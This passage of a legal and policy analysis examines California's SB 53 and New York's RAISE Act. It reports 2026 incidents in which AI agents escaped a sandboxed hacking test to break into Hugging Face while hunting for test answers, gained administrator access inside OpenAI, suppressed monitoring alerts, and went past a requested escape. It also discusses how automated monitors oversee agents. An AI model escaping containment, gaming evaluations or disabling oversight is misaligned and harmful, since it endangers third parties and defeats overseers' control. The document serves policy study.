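SB 53 required neither the August nor the September announcement, so the public learned of the finding sooner than the law guaranteed. The law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk still applies to both.

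OpenAI's legal framework has a gap in its coverage of internal use. It covers internally used models only "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets around oversight, which the statutes give as just one example of internal risk. If an employee used an unreleased model to attack a bank, the risk would fall within the statutory duty, but not clearly within the procedures OpenAI published to meet it.

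Outsiders had disputed OpenAI's use of the Critical threshold before the August announcement. Fortune (2026) reported on 25 July that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, and the founder of the Midas Project both thought an internal OpenAI model already appeared to meet the Critical criteria, based on their reading of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI did not designate any model as Critical until September. The critics relied on press reports while OpenAI relied on its own test data, and nobody outside the company had the authority to settle which reading was right.

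### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

An earlier dispute about OpenAI's thresholds had already raised the question of whether the company had violated SB 53. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as its first model with "High" cyber capability, one level below Critical. OpenAI said in the system card that this was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence the model had reached the threshold.

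The Midas Project alleged that the release broke SB 53, which obliges OpenAI to follow its own Preparedness Framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The framework requires special safeguards for models with high cyber risk, to guard against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

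OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify in the system card that the extra safeguards apply only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, based on indirect tests and the views of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

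Calvin answered that the text seemed unambiguous to him and that OpenAI should have followed its plan or changed it before the release. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked long-range autonomy, since the company admitted it had no definitive way to measure this and an earlier, weaker model had already led benchmarks for autonomous work. The second objection is more serious because, even on OpenAI's reading, the exemption from the safeguards rested on a negative finding from tests that OpenAI itself regarded as proxies. OpenAI took a precautionary approach to cyber capability, where it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, but not to autonomy.

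The first objection depends largely on when OpenAI adopted its reading. A clarification in the system card for the model in question looks like an exception for that model, but the same sentence added to the framework a month earlier would have been an ordinary revision, which SB 53 allows.

The case does not depend on the definition of catastrophic risk, because breaking a commitment in the framework is a violation even if the model could never have killed anyone. The good-faith exemption for reasonable statements applies to the rule on misleading statements, not to the duty to comply. OpenAI said it was confident in its compliance. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm, deny or comment on any investigation, which left the complaint without a public outcome.

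A similar complaint would be harder to bring against a later model, because OpenAI has since named the Frontier Governance Framework as its SB 53 document. In it, OpenAI promises only "appropriate" safeguards, so a watchdog would struggle to identify a missing one.

### Who checks the company's reading

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington, criticised this arrangement in a November 2025 paper arguing against copying SB 53 into federal law. The group objected that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It also objected that the law sets no minimum standard. On its reading, a large company could write that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it thinks them unimportant, and could drop a commitment by publishing an update. Even a company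 that found a substantial catastrophic risk in a deployed model would have no duty to reduce it.

A developer must still carry out whatever safeguards its framework describes, however modest. The group preferred New York's original RAISE Act, which required reasonable protocols and forbade releases that posed an unreasonable risk, but New York dropped that approach in its March 2026 amendment.

Gallagher gives examples of companies interpreting their own rules. In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, xAI set a rule against deploying a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent and said the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding. In February 2026 Google upgraded its Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent.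 Google first told the Midas Project that its evaluations of the older model applied to the upgrade, and later said it had done additional evaluations. A week after the upgrade Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led Gallagher to suspect that the upgrade had been running on an undisclosed new model.

Companies also have a reason to interpret test results favourably. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying it created an "enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities. Karnofsky did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable calls.

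The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published a reply a year later. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), with Scott Singer as lead writer, argues that AI changes too fast for lawmakers to know which rules will work, but that waiting leaves people exposed. SB 53 eases this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies, which hold most of the expertise, design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the claims. The report describes the law as a first step and calls on California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the state receives enough information about serious incidents.

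This is a good argument for disclosure but a weaker answer to the complaint about verification. SB 53 gives Cal OES confidential summaries and incident reports but does not require it to test models or inspect companies' results, so verification depends on work the state has yet to do. Both sides can cite the 2025 *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which proposed trusting and verifying and also warned that "transparency alone is insufficient". Some of the report's contributors have a stake in the system, since one now works at Cal OES, another works at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

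Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for stricter regulation. In June 2026, Anthropic recommended using SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk in proposed rules under which a government agency would oversee model testing. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports a similar change of position at OpenAI.

In September 2026, California addressed part of the verification problem with two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules on independence, and SB 813 would have let the state recognise private bodies that certify developers who volunteer. Those versions would have given developers credible outsiders to hire without requiring them to hire one. Both bills spent more than a year in the legislature, so the enacted versions may differ.

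Such an auditor could have examined the tests behind OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, for which the public had only the company's word, but could not have supplied a stricter standard. Gallagher likewise argues that an auditor who checked whether Anthropic had followed its legal framework would probably find that it had, because the framework is easy to follow.

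## Deciding whether an incident counts: the 2026 AI agent break-ins

Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state. In July 2026, about half a year after SB 53 took effect, AI agents (models with tools that let them act on their own) escaped from a test at OpenAI and attacked another company. The legislature had named AI-enabled hacking and loss of control in its findings as among the dangers behind the law. But OpenAI probably did not have to report the attack, because the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly, and the legislature had made the definition narrower in September 2025.

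### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The test ran in an isolated environment that was supposed to have no route to the open internet, but the models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a popular repository of AI models and open-source tools. By OpenAI's account, the models had reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to the test. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

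The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI only later connected the intrusion to its own test, and announced this on 21 July. Shortly afterwards, it was still unclear whether the agents had taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners.

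### How the four kinds of incident narrowed

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The table compares the text of 8 July 2025 with the one that became law.

| Kind of incident | Text of 8 July 2025 | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, modification of or removal of model weights | Any such event | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Harm from the materialisation of a catastrophic risk | Any such harm | Same words, but "catastrophic risk" itself is narrower |
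| Loss of control of a model | If it causes death, bodily injury, or damage to rights in money or property | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this | Any such event | Only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

The July text covered all foundation models, while the enacted text covers only frontier models.

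In its September analysis, the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the narrowing among the concessions to the bill's opponents and described it as limiting certain categories to events that "actually result in harm". That is accurate for stolen weights and loss of control, but deception can still count without harm if it shows the required increase in risk.

The concession fits badly with the legislature's reasons for requiring reports. The enacted law's findings, in AGORA's copy, describe timely reporting as essential so that authorities are "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". If a thief copied a frontier model's weights in March and first used them in an attack that injured somebody in October, the developer would have nothing to report for seven months, when the police would have had the best chance of recovering the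 weights.

The Future of Privacy Forum's summary of the law wrongly lists "major property damage" as one of the results that make loss of control reportable. The July text included property damage of any size, but the legislature removed it before passing the bill.

New York's amended RAISE Act has the same four kinds of incident. The first version, which the legislature passed in June 2025, was much broader. It would have required a developer to report a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", a critical failure of its controls, or the escape of model weights, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. California's SB 1047 had a similar list. Both states' early definitions covered near misses, but the one they ended up with mostly doesn't.

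### Was anyone hurt?

Two of the four kinds of incident, including loss of control, require a death or injury. The statute does not define loss of control, but in the Hugging Face case the agents were plainly outside OpenAI's control in any ordinary sense. However, neither KQED's account nor the reports of the lawsuit that followed in November mention a death or injury. Without one, the event cannot be a reportable loss of control.

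For the same reason, the provision on weights does not apply. Hugging Face stores the weights of many models, so an intruder there might reach some, but the provision covers only frontier models' weights and also requires an injury.

"Bodily injury" is a lower bar than the "serious injury" in the definition of catastrophic risk, so one person's broken finger would meet it. It probably does not include distress, since a California appeal court held in *Chatton v. National Union* (1992), an insurance case, that the phrase means physical injury. The injury can be indirect. If an escaped agent crashed a hospital's network and a patient died because their ambulance was diverted, the loss of control would have caused a death, and the developer would have to report it even though one death is 50 short of the size test.

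The Hugging Face break-in would almost certainly have counted under the July 2025 text, which set no minimum for damage, because the company had to spend money investigating and repairing its systems.

### Can a small harm be a catastrophic risk that has materialised?

The provision on materialised risk does not mention injury, so damage to property can satisfy it. It is unclear how much damage this takes.

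On a strict reading, a catastrophic risk materialises only when the actual harm passes the size test, because the risk is a risk of harm on that scale. KQED read the law this way when it described reportable incidents as those that kill or injure someone or "cause catastrophic harm". On a wider reading, the risk materialises when the dangerous incident happens, and any resulting harm is reportable, even if it was small only by luck.

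Suppose a model gives expert help to a group making a nerve agent for an attack that could kill 200 people, but the group's device leaks early and kills 12. On the strict reading, the developer has nothing to report, because nobody stole the weights, the model did what its user asked and so was not out of control, and it deceived nobody. Yet the developer would have to report a stolen model that led to one broken arm. This odd result favours the wider reading. The wording also supports it, because the statute requires "harm resulting from" the materialisation without specifying how much harm. Courts must also construe SB 53 liberally under its own terms.

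The strict reading has some support too. The statute defines a catastrophic risk partly by its size, and the legislature wrote "death or bodily injury" where it wanted a low bar for an incident. A court could reasonably go either way. A developer in doubt should report, since the state keeps the reports confidential and an unnecessary one does the developer little harm.

Even the wider reading does not settle the Hugging Face case, because there must still have been a catastrophic risk that materialised. The conduct test is easier to meet than the size test. OpenAI's staff told the models to hack, but nobody sent them to Hugging Face or supervised them there, and they had evaded their developer's control. The size test depends on how the risk is described. A foreseeable risk that agents would break into one repository to find test answers is probably not a risk of a billion-dollar loss, but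 a risk that hundreds of agents with strong hacking abilities and no filters would be loose on the internet for days might be. Harm could have spread because many developers download software from Hugging Face, and the NotPetya attack began with a single software update.

This is the best argument that OpenAI was required to report the break-in. OpenAI could respond that its agents were trying to get test answers and that nothing suggests they tried to destroy property or spread further. Based on the public evidence, that response is probably good enough, though no court has considered it.

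### Deception and the exception for evaluations

SB 53 makes an exception for evaluations only in its provision on deception, so KQED also overstated the exception when it wrote that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. If an agent escaped from a test and someone died, the developer would have to report the loss of control whatever kind of test it was. The reporting requirement also covers unreleased models, because the reporting form must include whether an incident was associated with internal use.

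The deception provision's exception applies only to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer to subvert its controls. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not to produce an escape from the test environment, so the exception probably does not cover the escape.

Another event in 2026 fits the exception better. According to KQED, a researcher testing an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model in April asked it to escape from isolation and report back. The model did so, then went further than asked and found a way to reach the wider internet. The exception covers any deception involved in the requested escape, but it is doubtful whether it covers the rest. A developer that wants to rely on the exception should write down before a test begins which behaviour the test is meant to draw out.

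The Hugging Face break-in may still not meet the remaining conditions. The model must use "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer", and getting through a technical barrier does not necessarily deceive anyone. Using stolen credentials is a form of impersonation, but as far as the reports show, the agents used the credentials against Hugging Face, and deceiving a third party does not count.

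If there was deception, the event would also have to demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI's own statements provide some evidence on this point. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that the company called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now work around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed.

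The statute does not say what baseline "increased" risk is measured against. The natural one is the level of risk that the developer had already recognised, since an event can only "demonstrate" an increase to someone who did not know about it. But once the first escape of its kind has shown that the risk is greater than people thought, later ones may show nothing new, so a developer could argue that its duty to report weakens as escapes become routine. A court might avoid this problem by comparing the model with earlier models instead.

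The table shows how the break-in fares under each version of the two states' rules.

| Text | Provision closest to the break-in | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Model acts other than at a user's request, with demonstrable evidence of increased risk of critical harm | Probably |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Almost the same | Probably |
| SB 53, text of 8 July 2025 | Loss of control that damages rights in money or property | Almost certainly |
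| SB 53 as enacted, and RAISE Act as amended | Harm from a materialised catastrophic risk, or deception of the developer | Probably not |

### What officials and lawmakers said

KQED asked Wiener, the law's author, about the gap. He said he still thought the law was strong, and that he had worked hard with the governor on a bill that was "meaningful and impactful, and that he would sign". He also said the work was not finished, because AI keeps changing. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which sponsored SB 53, called the break-in "scary" and the first big example of a highly capable model getting out in a way that harmed a third party. He objected that OpenAI could not say how it would prevent another one.

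Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute compared the incident to a break-in by a foreign state, which he said people would call "a dangerous act of cyber-espionage" and which could lead to an indictment or sanctions. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the incident, so the state may have known about it anyway. But developers had no duty to report it, so one that preferred silence could probably have kept silent lawfully. The public first learned of the attack from the victim.

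Pennsylvania's Attorney General joined a coalition demanding more transparency from OpenAI. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Attorney General's office, says the company "released" an experimental model. That is misleading under SB 53, because a developer deploys a model only by making it available to a third party, and these models escaped from an internal test. The test therefore did not trigger the duty to publish a transparency report, but it did trigger the duty to manage risks from internal use.

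### When the clock starts

If the break-in had counted, OpenAI would have had 15 days from "discovering" it to tell Cal OES. The break-in was announced on 21 July, so the report would have been due by 5 August at the latest. If New York's act had been in force, its 72-hour limit would have run out by 24 July. New York kept that limit from the first version of the RAISE Act when it replaced the definition, so from 2027 developers will have 72 hours to report any event on a short list.

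Both deadlines depend on what the company notices. California alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had left the test environment. SB 53's deadline starts running only when the company discovers the incident. New York's can start earlier, when someone at the company learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred.

Poor monitoring could be a violation in another way. A large developer's framework must describe how it identifies critical safety incidents, so a company that promised round-the-clock monitoring in its framework and did not provide it would have broken that framework.

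### The other break-ins of 2026

The day before OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack, it disclosed that it had paused another unreleased model, which had escaped from an isolated environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. In the complaint, California lists further attacks by OpenAI's agents on informational websites, databases of widely used code and foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information.

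In July, KQED could name only OpenAI and Anthropic as frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures. By November, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, OpenAI and other firms had disclosed a series of them. The firms often disclosed a breach weeks or months after it happened, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found it. The cases now include breaches during tests at Anthropic, Meta and Google, and a break-in at a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

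Most of these incidents get the same answer as the Hugging Face one. A breach can count even if it happened during a test, but without an injury it can count only as a materialised catastrophic risk or as deception that shows increased risk. The post on GitHub is an easy case because, although it may have been a loss of control, it is hard to see what harm it did.

Break-ins at health systems need more care because they can more easily lead to injury. An agent that only reads or copies patients' records causes no physical injury, however serious the breach of privacy. But if the agent changed a record and a patient received the wrong drug as a result, one injury would make the loss of control reportable. A developer whose agent has entered a health system therefore has to find out whether the agent altered anything before ruling out a duty to report.

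Two events inside OpenAI come closer to the statutory wording. California alleges that a swarm of agents compromised the company's infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. If those systems held the weights of a frontier model, this could be the unauthorised access that the July 2025 text covered even without an injury. The enacted text does not make it reportable on that ground, although a model that can reach its own weights may be close to copying itself elsewhere.

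In the other event, OpenAI said in early October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Suppressing an alert hides something from the developer, so it is a more natural example of deception than breaking out of a test. Because the agents were working inside the company, the exception for evaluations would not apply unless someone had set this up as a test of deception. Whether OpenAI had to report the event then depends on whether the agents did this or only could have, and on how much it increased the risk of catastrophic harm. Of the events made public in 2026, this one most plausibly falls under the provision on deception. If OpenAI did report it, the report is confidential.

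### The Attorney General's suit

Attorney General Rob Bonta could act whether or not the Hugging Face attack counted as a critical safety incident. His office announced a formal investigation of the attack in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court, in what Reuters described as the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks.

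The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code that lets public officers abate a public nuisance. It does not cite SB 53. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* and the Associated Press describe the same two claims.

This does not completely exclude SB 53 from the case. Under the Unfair Competition Law, California courts treat a breach of almost any other statute as an "unlawful" practice, so the state could use a violation of SB 53 to support that claim without citing the act in the caption. Some of its allegations resemble SB 53's duties:

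- Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its frontier AI framework, so the allegation would fit if the policies were part of that document.
- He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how securely it tested its models and how closely it monitored them. SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements, but only about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework.
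- He alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". The definition of catastrophic risk also requires foreseeability, but of a harm above the set size. Foreseeing a break-in is not enough.

The claims Bonta chose avoid these complications. To prove a deceptive practice under the Unfair Competition Law, the state has to show that the statements were likely to deceive people, whatever risk they concerned. The maximum civil penalty is $2,500 per violation, compared with $1 million under SB 53, but there may be many violations. A judge can also order changes to the business under that law or the nuisance claim, whereas SB 53's penalty clause provides for monetary penalties. Bonta wants such an order and wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky.

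The nuisance claim looks harder to win. In California, a public nuisance has to affect a community or a considerable number of people, and OpenAI could argue that its agents attacked a limited number of organisations. The state argues that the danger extends to any service that relies on a computer or an internet connection. A helpful precedent for the state is *People v. ConAgra* (2017), where an appeal court upheld liability against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing of the hazard. That may be why the state repeatedly alleges in its complaint that OpenAI acted "knowingly". But lead paint was already on the walls of a great many houses, whereas much of the harm that Bonta fears from AI agents has not happened.

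According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint does not sort these incidents into SB 53's categories, and some may be minor. But if none of them hurt anyone, SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report few or none of them. The state learned the figure after it had opened an investigation.

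Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing that investigation. He says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen communications, and withheld details of the full range of incidents, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).

OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports since the break-in and strengthened its safeguards, and would continue to work constructively with the Attorney General's office. The state makes its allegations "on information and belief", and no court has tested them.

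### Changing what companies must report

In August 2026, a month after the break-in, OpenAI proposed that California amend SB 53. Lawmakers had little time to act, because 31 August was the last day of the two-year session for passing most bills, and the newly elected legislature does not convene until 7 December. On 16 September, OpenAI voluntarily published a framework for disclosing such incidents, and said it would lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain".

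An amendment could widen the definition in several ways, and the events of 2026 are a good test of each:

- The legislature could restore the July 2025 wording on loss of control, which included damage to money or property. That would cover Hugging Face. It would also cover an agent that ran up a 40-dollar bill on someone else's account, and it would miss a dangerous escape that happened to cost nobody anything.
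- It could make loss of control reportable when it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, as deception already is. This would cover near misses, but each report would then depend on an argument about the definition of catastrophic risk and on the missing baseline.
- It could name the event itself, for example a frontier model gaining unauthorised access to a computer system that belongs to someone other than its developer. A company could apply this quickly, with no estimate of deaths or dollars, and it would cover Hugging Face and the health databases. The agents that suppressed OpenAI's monitoring would need a separate provision.

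The third option suits a reporting rule best, because a company usually has to decide within days and knows least about the harm at the start. It would produce more reports, but an office that receives 80 a year can read them all. New York may be able to adopt it without new legislation, since its new office can consider further reporting requirements by rule.

The public will learn little from California's current system. Incident reports are exempt from the Public Records Act, though the Attorney General and Cal OES may share them with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Beginning on 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce annual reports on the incidents it has reviewed, with the details anonymised and combined. Members of the public can also report incidents, so Hugging Face could have filed a report, but Cal OES can choose whether to review it.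 The annual report covers only critical safety incidents, so the first one could correctly list none for 2026 even if the Attorney General is right about all 80 losses of control.

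## Loss of control and AI-run AI research under the definition

The 2026 break-ins were much less serious than the disaster that worries many AI researchers most, in which a system far more capable than today's escapes human control and kills millions of people, or everyone, within weeks. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act mentions AGI or superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people across cognitive tasks). Whether the laws address such a disaster depends on how broadly their definition of catastrophic risk can be read and on what companies must do under it.

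### Why a floor of 51 people also covers millions

The size test has a minimum but no maximum, so it covers a harm that kills 51 people and one that kills ten million. Evading control is one of the three listed kinds of conduct. The computing threshold also has no upper limit, so models trained with 2 × 10^26 and 10^28 operations are both frontier models. Applying the definition doesn't require settling whether a model is AGI, which companies could dispute for years.

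The laws also apply before a model is released. A risk counts if it comes from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, and a large developer's framework must address internal use, including models that circumvent oversight. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) linked that requirement to growing concern about advanced systems that evade the controls meant to govern them. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, Dean Ball, a policy writer who has since joined OpenAI, called both laws' references to loss of control a "vague but nonetheless clear nod" to one kind of risk from automated AI research.

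The findings in AGORA's copy of SB 53 name loss of control as a danger, but New York's do not. The operative definitions are identical, but a lawyer arguing that the New York act is aimed at loss of control would have less text to cite.

This argument is sound about which disasters the definition covers. Even a takeover that killed almost nobody might qualify, since an AI system that emptied a country's banks would have taken far more than a billion dollars of property. If the system seized only political power, though, that loss would not count toward the size test. The argument has problems when applied to what a company must do about the risk beforehand.

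### When the developer rates the risk as very low

The definition covers only a foreseeable and material risk, and the developer makes the first judgment on both points.

Claiming that a loss of control was unforeseeable is the weaker excuse, because the companies have described the danger themselves. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI admits that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor.

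Whether a risk is material is more open to dispute. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development was very low. METR examined the argument with access to some non-public material and concluded, in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) published original and updated versions of the review on 8 May and expected Anthropic to revise the public report. METR criticized Anthropic's argument, so the risk itself may still have been very low.

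Neither statute requires a court to weigh a risk's magnitude alongside its probability, the approach in *Basic v. Levinson*. If a court did so, even a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone alive would be material, since it comes to more than 800,000 expected deaths.

A company that decides its risk is immaterial must still have a framework that covers capabilities that "could pose" a catastrophic risk. It probably also has to send the state a summary of the assessment behind its decision. One California provision requires summaries of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use, and another describes the same documents as assessments of "the potential for catastrophic risk". A company can assess the potential for a risk and find none, so the second phrase suggests that the requirement includes assessments that find no risk. New York's act uses both phrases.

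The rule against misleading statements helps a little. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and a company has a weaker claim to that exemption if it repeats a "very low" rating after an outside reviewer has found the argument for it inadequate. But a company can avoid this problem by not inviting a reviewer who might disagree, because its framework only has to describe its approach to using third parties.

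Vague frameworks make these judgments harder to challenge. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that discretionary language limits what regulators can verify, and that companies' habit of deferring details limits what anyone can assess before a risk materialises. Deferring details is tolerable if a company can learn from its first mistake, but much more dangerous if that mistake could be irreversible.

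### The same duties for 51 casualties and for extinction

The lack of a severity scale can distort priorities even among today's risks, and it matters most for extreme harms such as extinction. A framework "may include multiple-tiered thresholds", so a company can treat extinction more seriously than an attack on one building, but it can also put both in one tier with the same safeguards.

Lawmakers could have asked companies how much effort they put into safety, which companies can measure. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic reported that safety work took about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026. For research led by AI, the share was about 12 percent. Anthropic called the figures conservative because it counted computing as capability work when it served safety and capability equally. Neither state requires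 companies to report this share, and a company could halve it without violating either law unless its framework promised otherwise.

The maximum penalties are low too. OpenAI reports that the 90th-percentile user in its research organisation uses more than $7,000 of tokens (the units of text that models process) a day at its public prices. California's maximum penalty of $1 million would cover less than five months of that person's usage. A court can set the penalty according to the severity of the violation, but cannot exceed the maximum, even if the company's neglect endangered everyone.

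### Reports that arrive too late

Fifteen days is a reasonable time to report a theft of model weights that led to one death. A report would be of little use if a system had permanently escaped and was killing people on a large scale, and it would be impossible after human extinction.

The 24-hour rule does not solve this because it applies only after a critical safety incident has occurred, and only if the developer finds that the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. If staff learn that their model is likely to escape the next day, but it has not yet hurt or deceived anyone, the rule does not require them to report it.

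Defenders of incident reporting can answer that big accidents usually follow smaller ones, which the state can learn from. That answer would be stronger if the laws covered the smaller accidents. Most of the 2026 escapes probably fell outside the laws because nobody was hurt.

Any early warning therefore has to come from the frameworks, whistleblowers and the confidential summaries of internal-use risk. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made the internal-use assessments public, but legislators dropped that requirement in September 2025, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. Cal OES must limit access to the summaries to staff with a specific need to know.

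California's law lets Cal OES share incident reports with other authorities, but that provision leaves out the internal-use summaries. Cal OES might argue that a federal official has a "need to know", but the text doesn't settle whether that would be enough. New York's act is clearer. The New York State Senate's text lets the new office send the summaries to other government bodies and requires it to consider sending them to the Attorney General. A danger of this size would need a national response, so California should add the same permission.

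### Why AI-run research is the hard case

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems carrying out the research that produces more capable AI systems. In Carnegie's November 2026 report, Ziosi and colleagues reserve the term for AI that fully automates AI research and development, which they think could cause an "intelligence explosion". Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that the field had not reached that point.

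Automating AI research does not meet any clause of the conduct test. A model that designs experiments and writes training code on its developer's instructions is not helping with a weapon, committing a listed crime or evading anyone's control, whether it does 1 percent of the company's research or all of it. The definition applies only if the developer can foresee that the research will lead to harm that meets the statutory threshold through one of the listed kinds of conduct.

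A careful developer can foresee its current model designing a successor that escapes and shuts down a power grid, killing hundreds of people. The developer's "development" of the successor would have materially contributed to the deaths, so it should consider what the successor might do before letting the current model design it. But nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, and after three or four generations the forecast may be so uncertain that the developer can plausibly call the risk of any particular harm immaterial.

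Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* treats automated research as amplifying other risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control. This fits the structure of the statutes well. Much of the danger comes from speed, and *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that if AI systems rapidly improve their own dangerous capabilities, governments may not recognise a new threat in time to respond.

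Neither law takes speed into account. Ball's most conservative forecast was that automated research would produce noticeably better models every one to two months. At that pace, a company could start using two or three new models internally between quarterly summaries, and at least six between annual reviews of its framework. His most extreme forecast was superintelligence within a few months to two years of automated research starting in earnest. A member of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied to the essay that AI was still speeding up research by less than 50 percent overall, and expected an explosion in AI progress only around the time of full automation.

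The definition also applies to one model at a time, while the acceleration comes from everything a company runs. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra to more secure research environments after early evidence suggested that it had critical cyber abilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, but the allocation to other models rose enough to offset about 85 percent of the decline. As a result, the total in the training workloads OpenAI analysed barely changed.

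OpenAI and Anthropic list automated research as a risk in their voluntary policies but not in the documents they wrote for SB 53. Those documents may cover it under another category, but that would make it harder for a watchdog to identify a broken promise.

### How much research AI already does

Two sets of company figures from September 2026 show how quickly this problem is developing.

Anthropic used a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic estimated from internal records, including Slack messages, that Claude worked at this level on 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. It put more than 90 percent of the work at AL3 or above, where AI at least collaborates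 with people, and none at AL5.

The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were running on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in one month, or at least 21,000. A second system reviewed activity afterwards and referred about 50 cases a week to people. Most of the oversight of these agents is therefore automated, so a model that learned to fool the monitors would escape nearly all of that oversight.

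By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than humans. The company said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set the priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

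These figures are useful but weak evidence. Both companies measured themselves, and OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks had succeeded. OpenAI called its measurements "still preliminary" and warned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with them. The two companies' figures cannot be compared, because one is a share of the work and the other a ratio of hours. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees', which could eventually allow an independent check.

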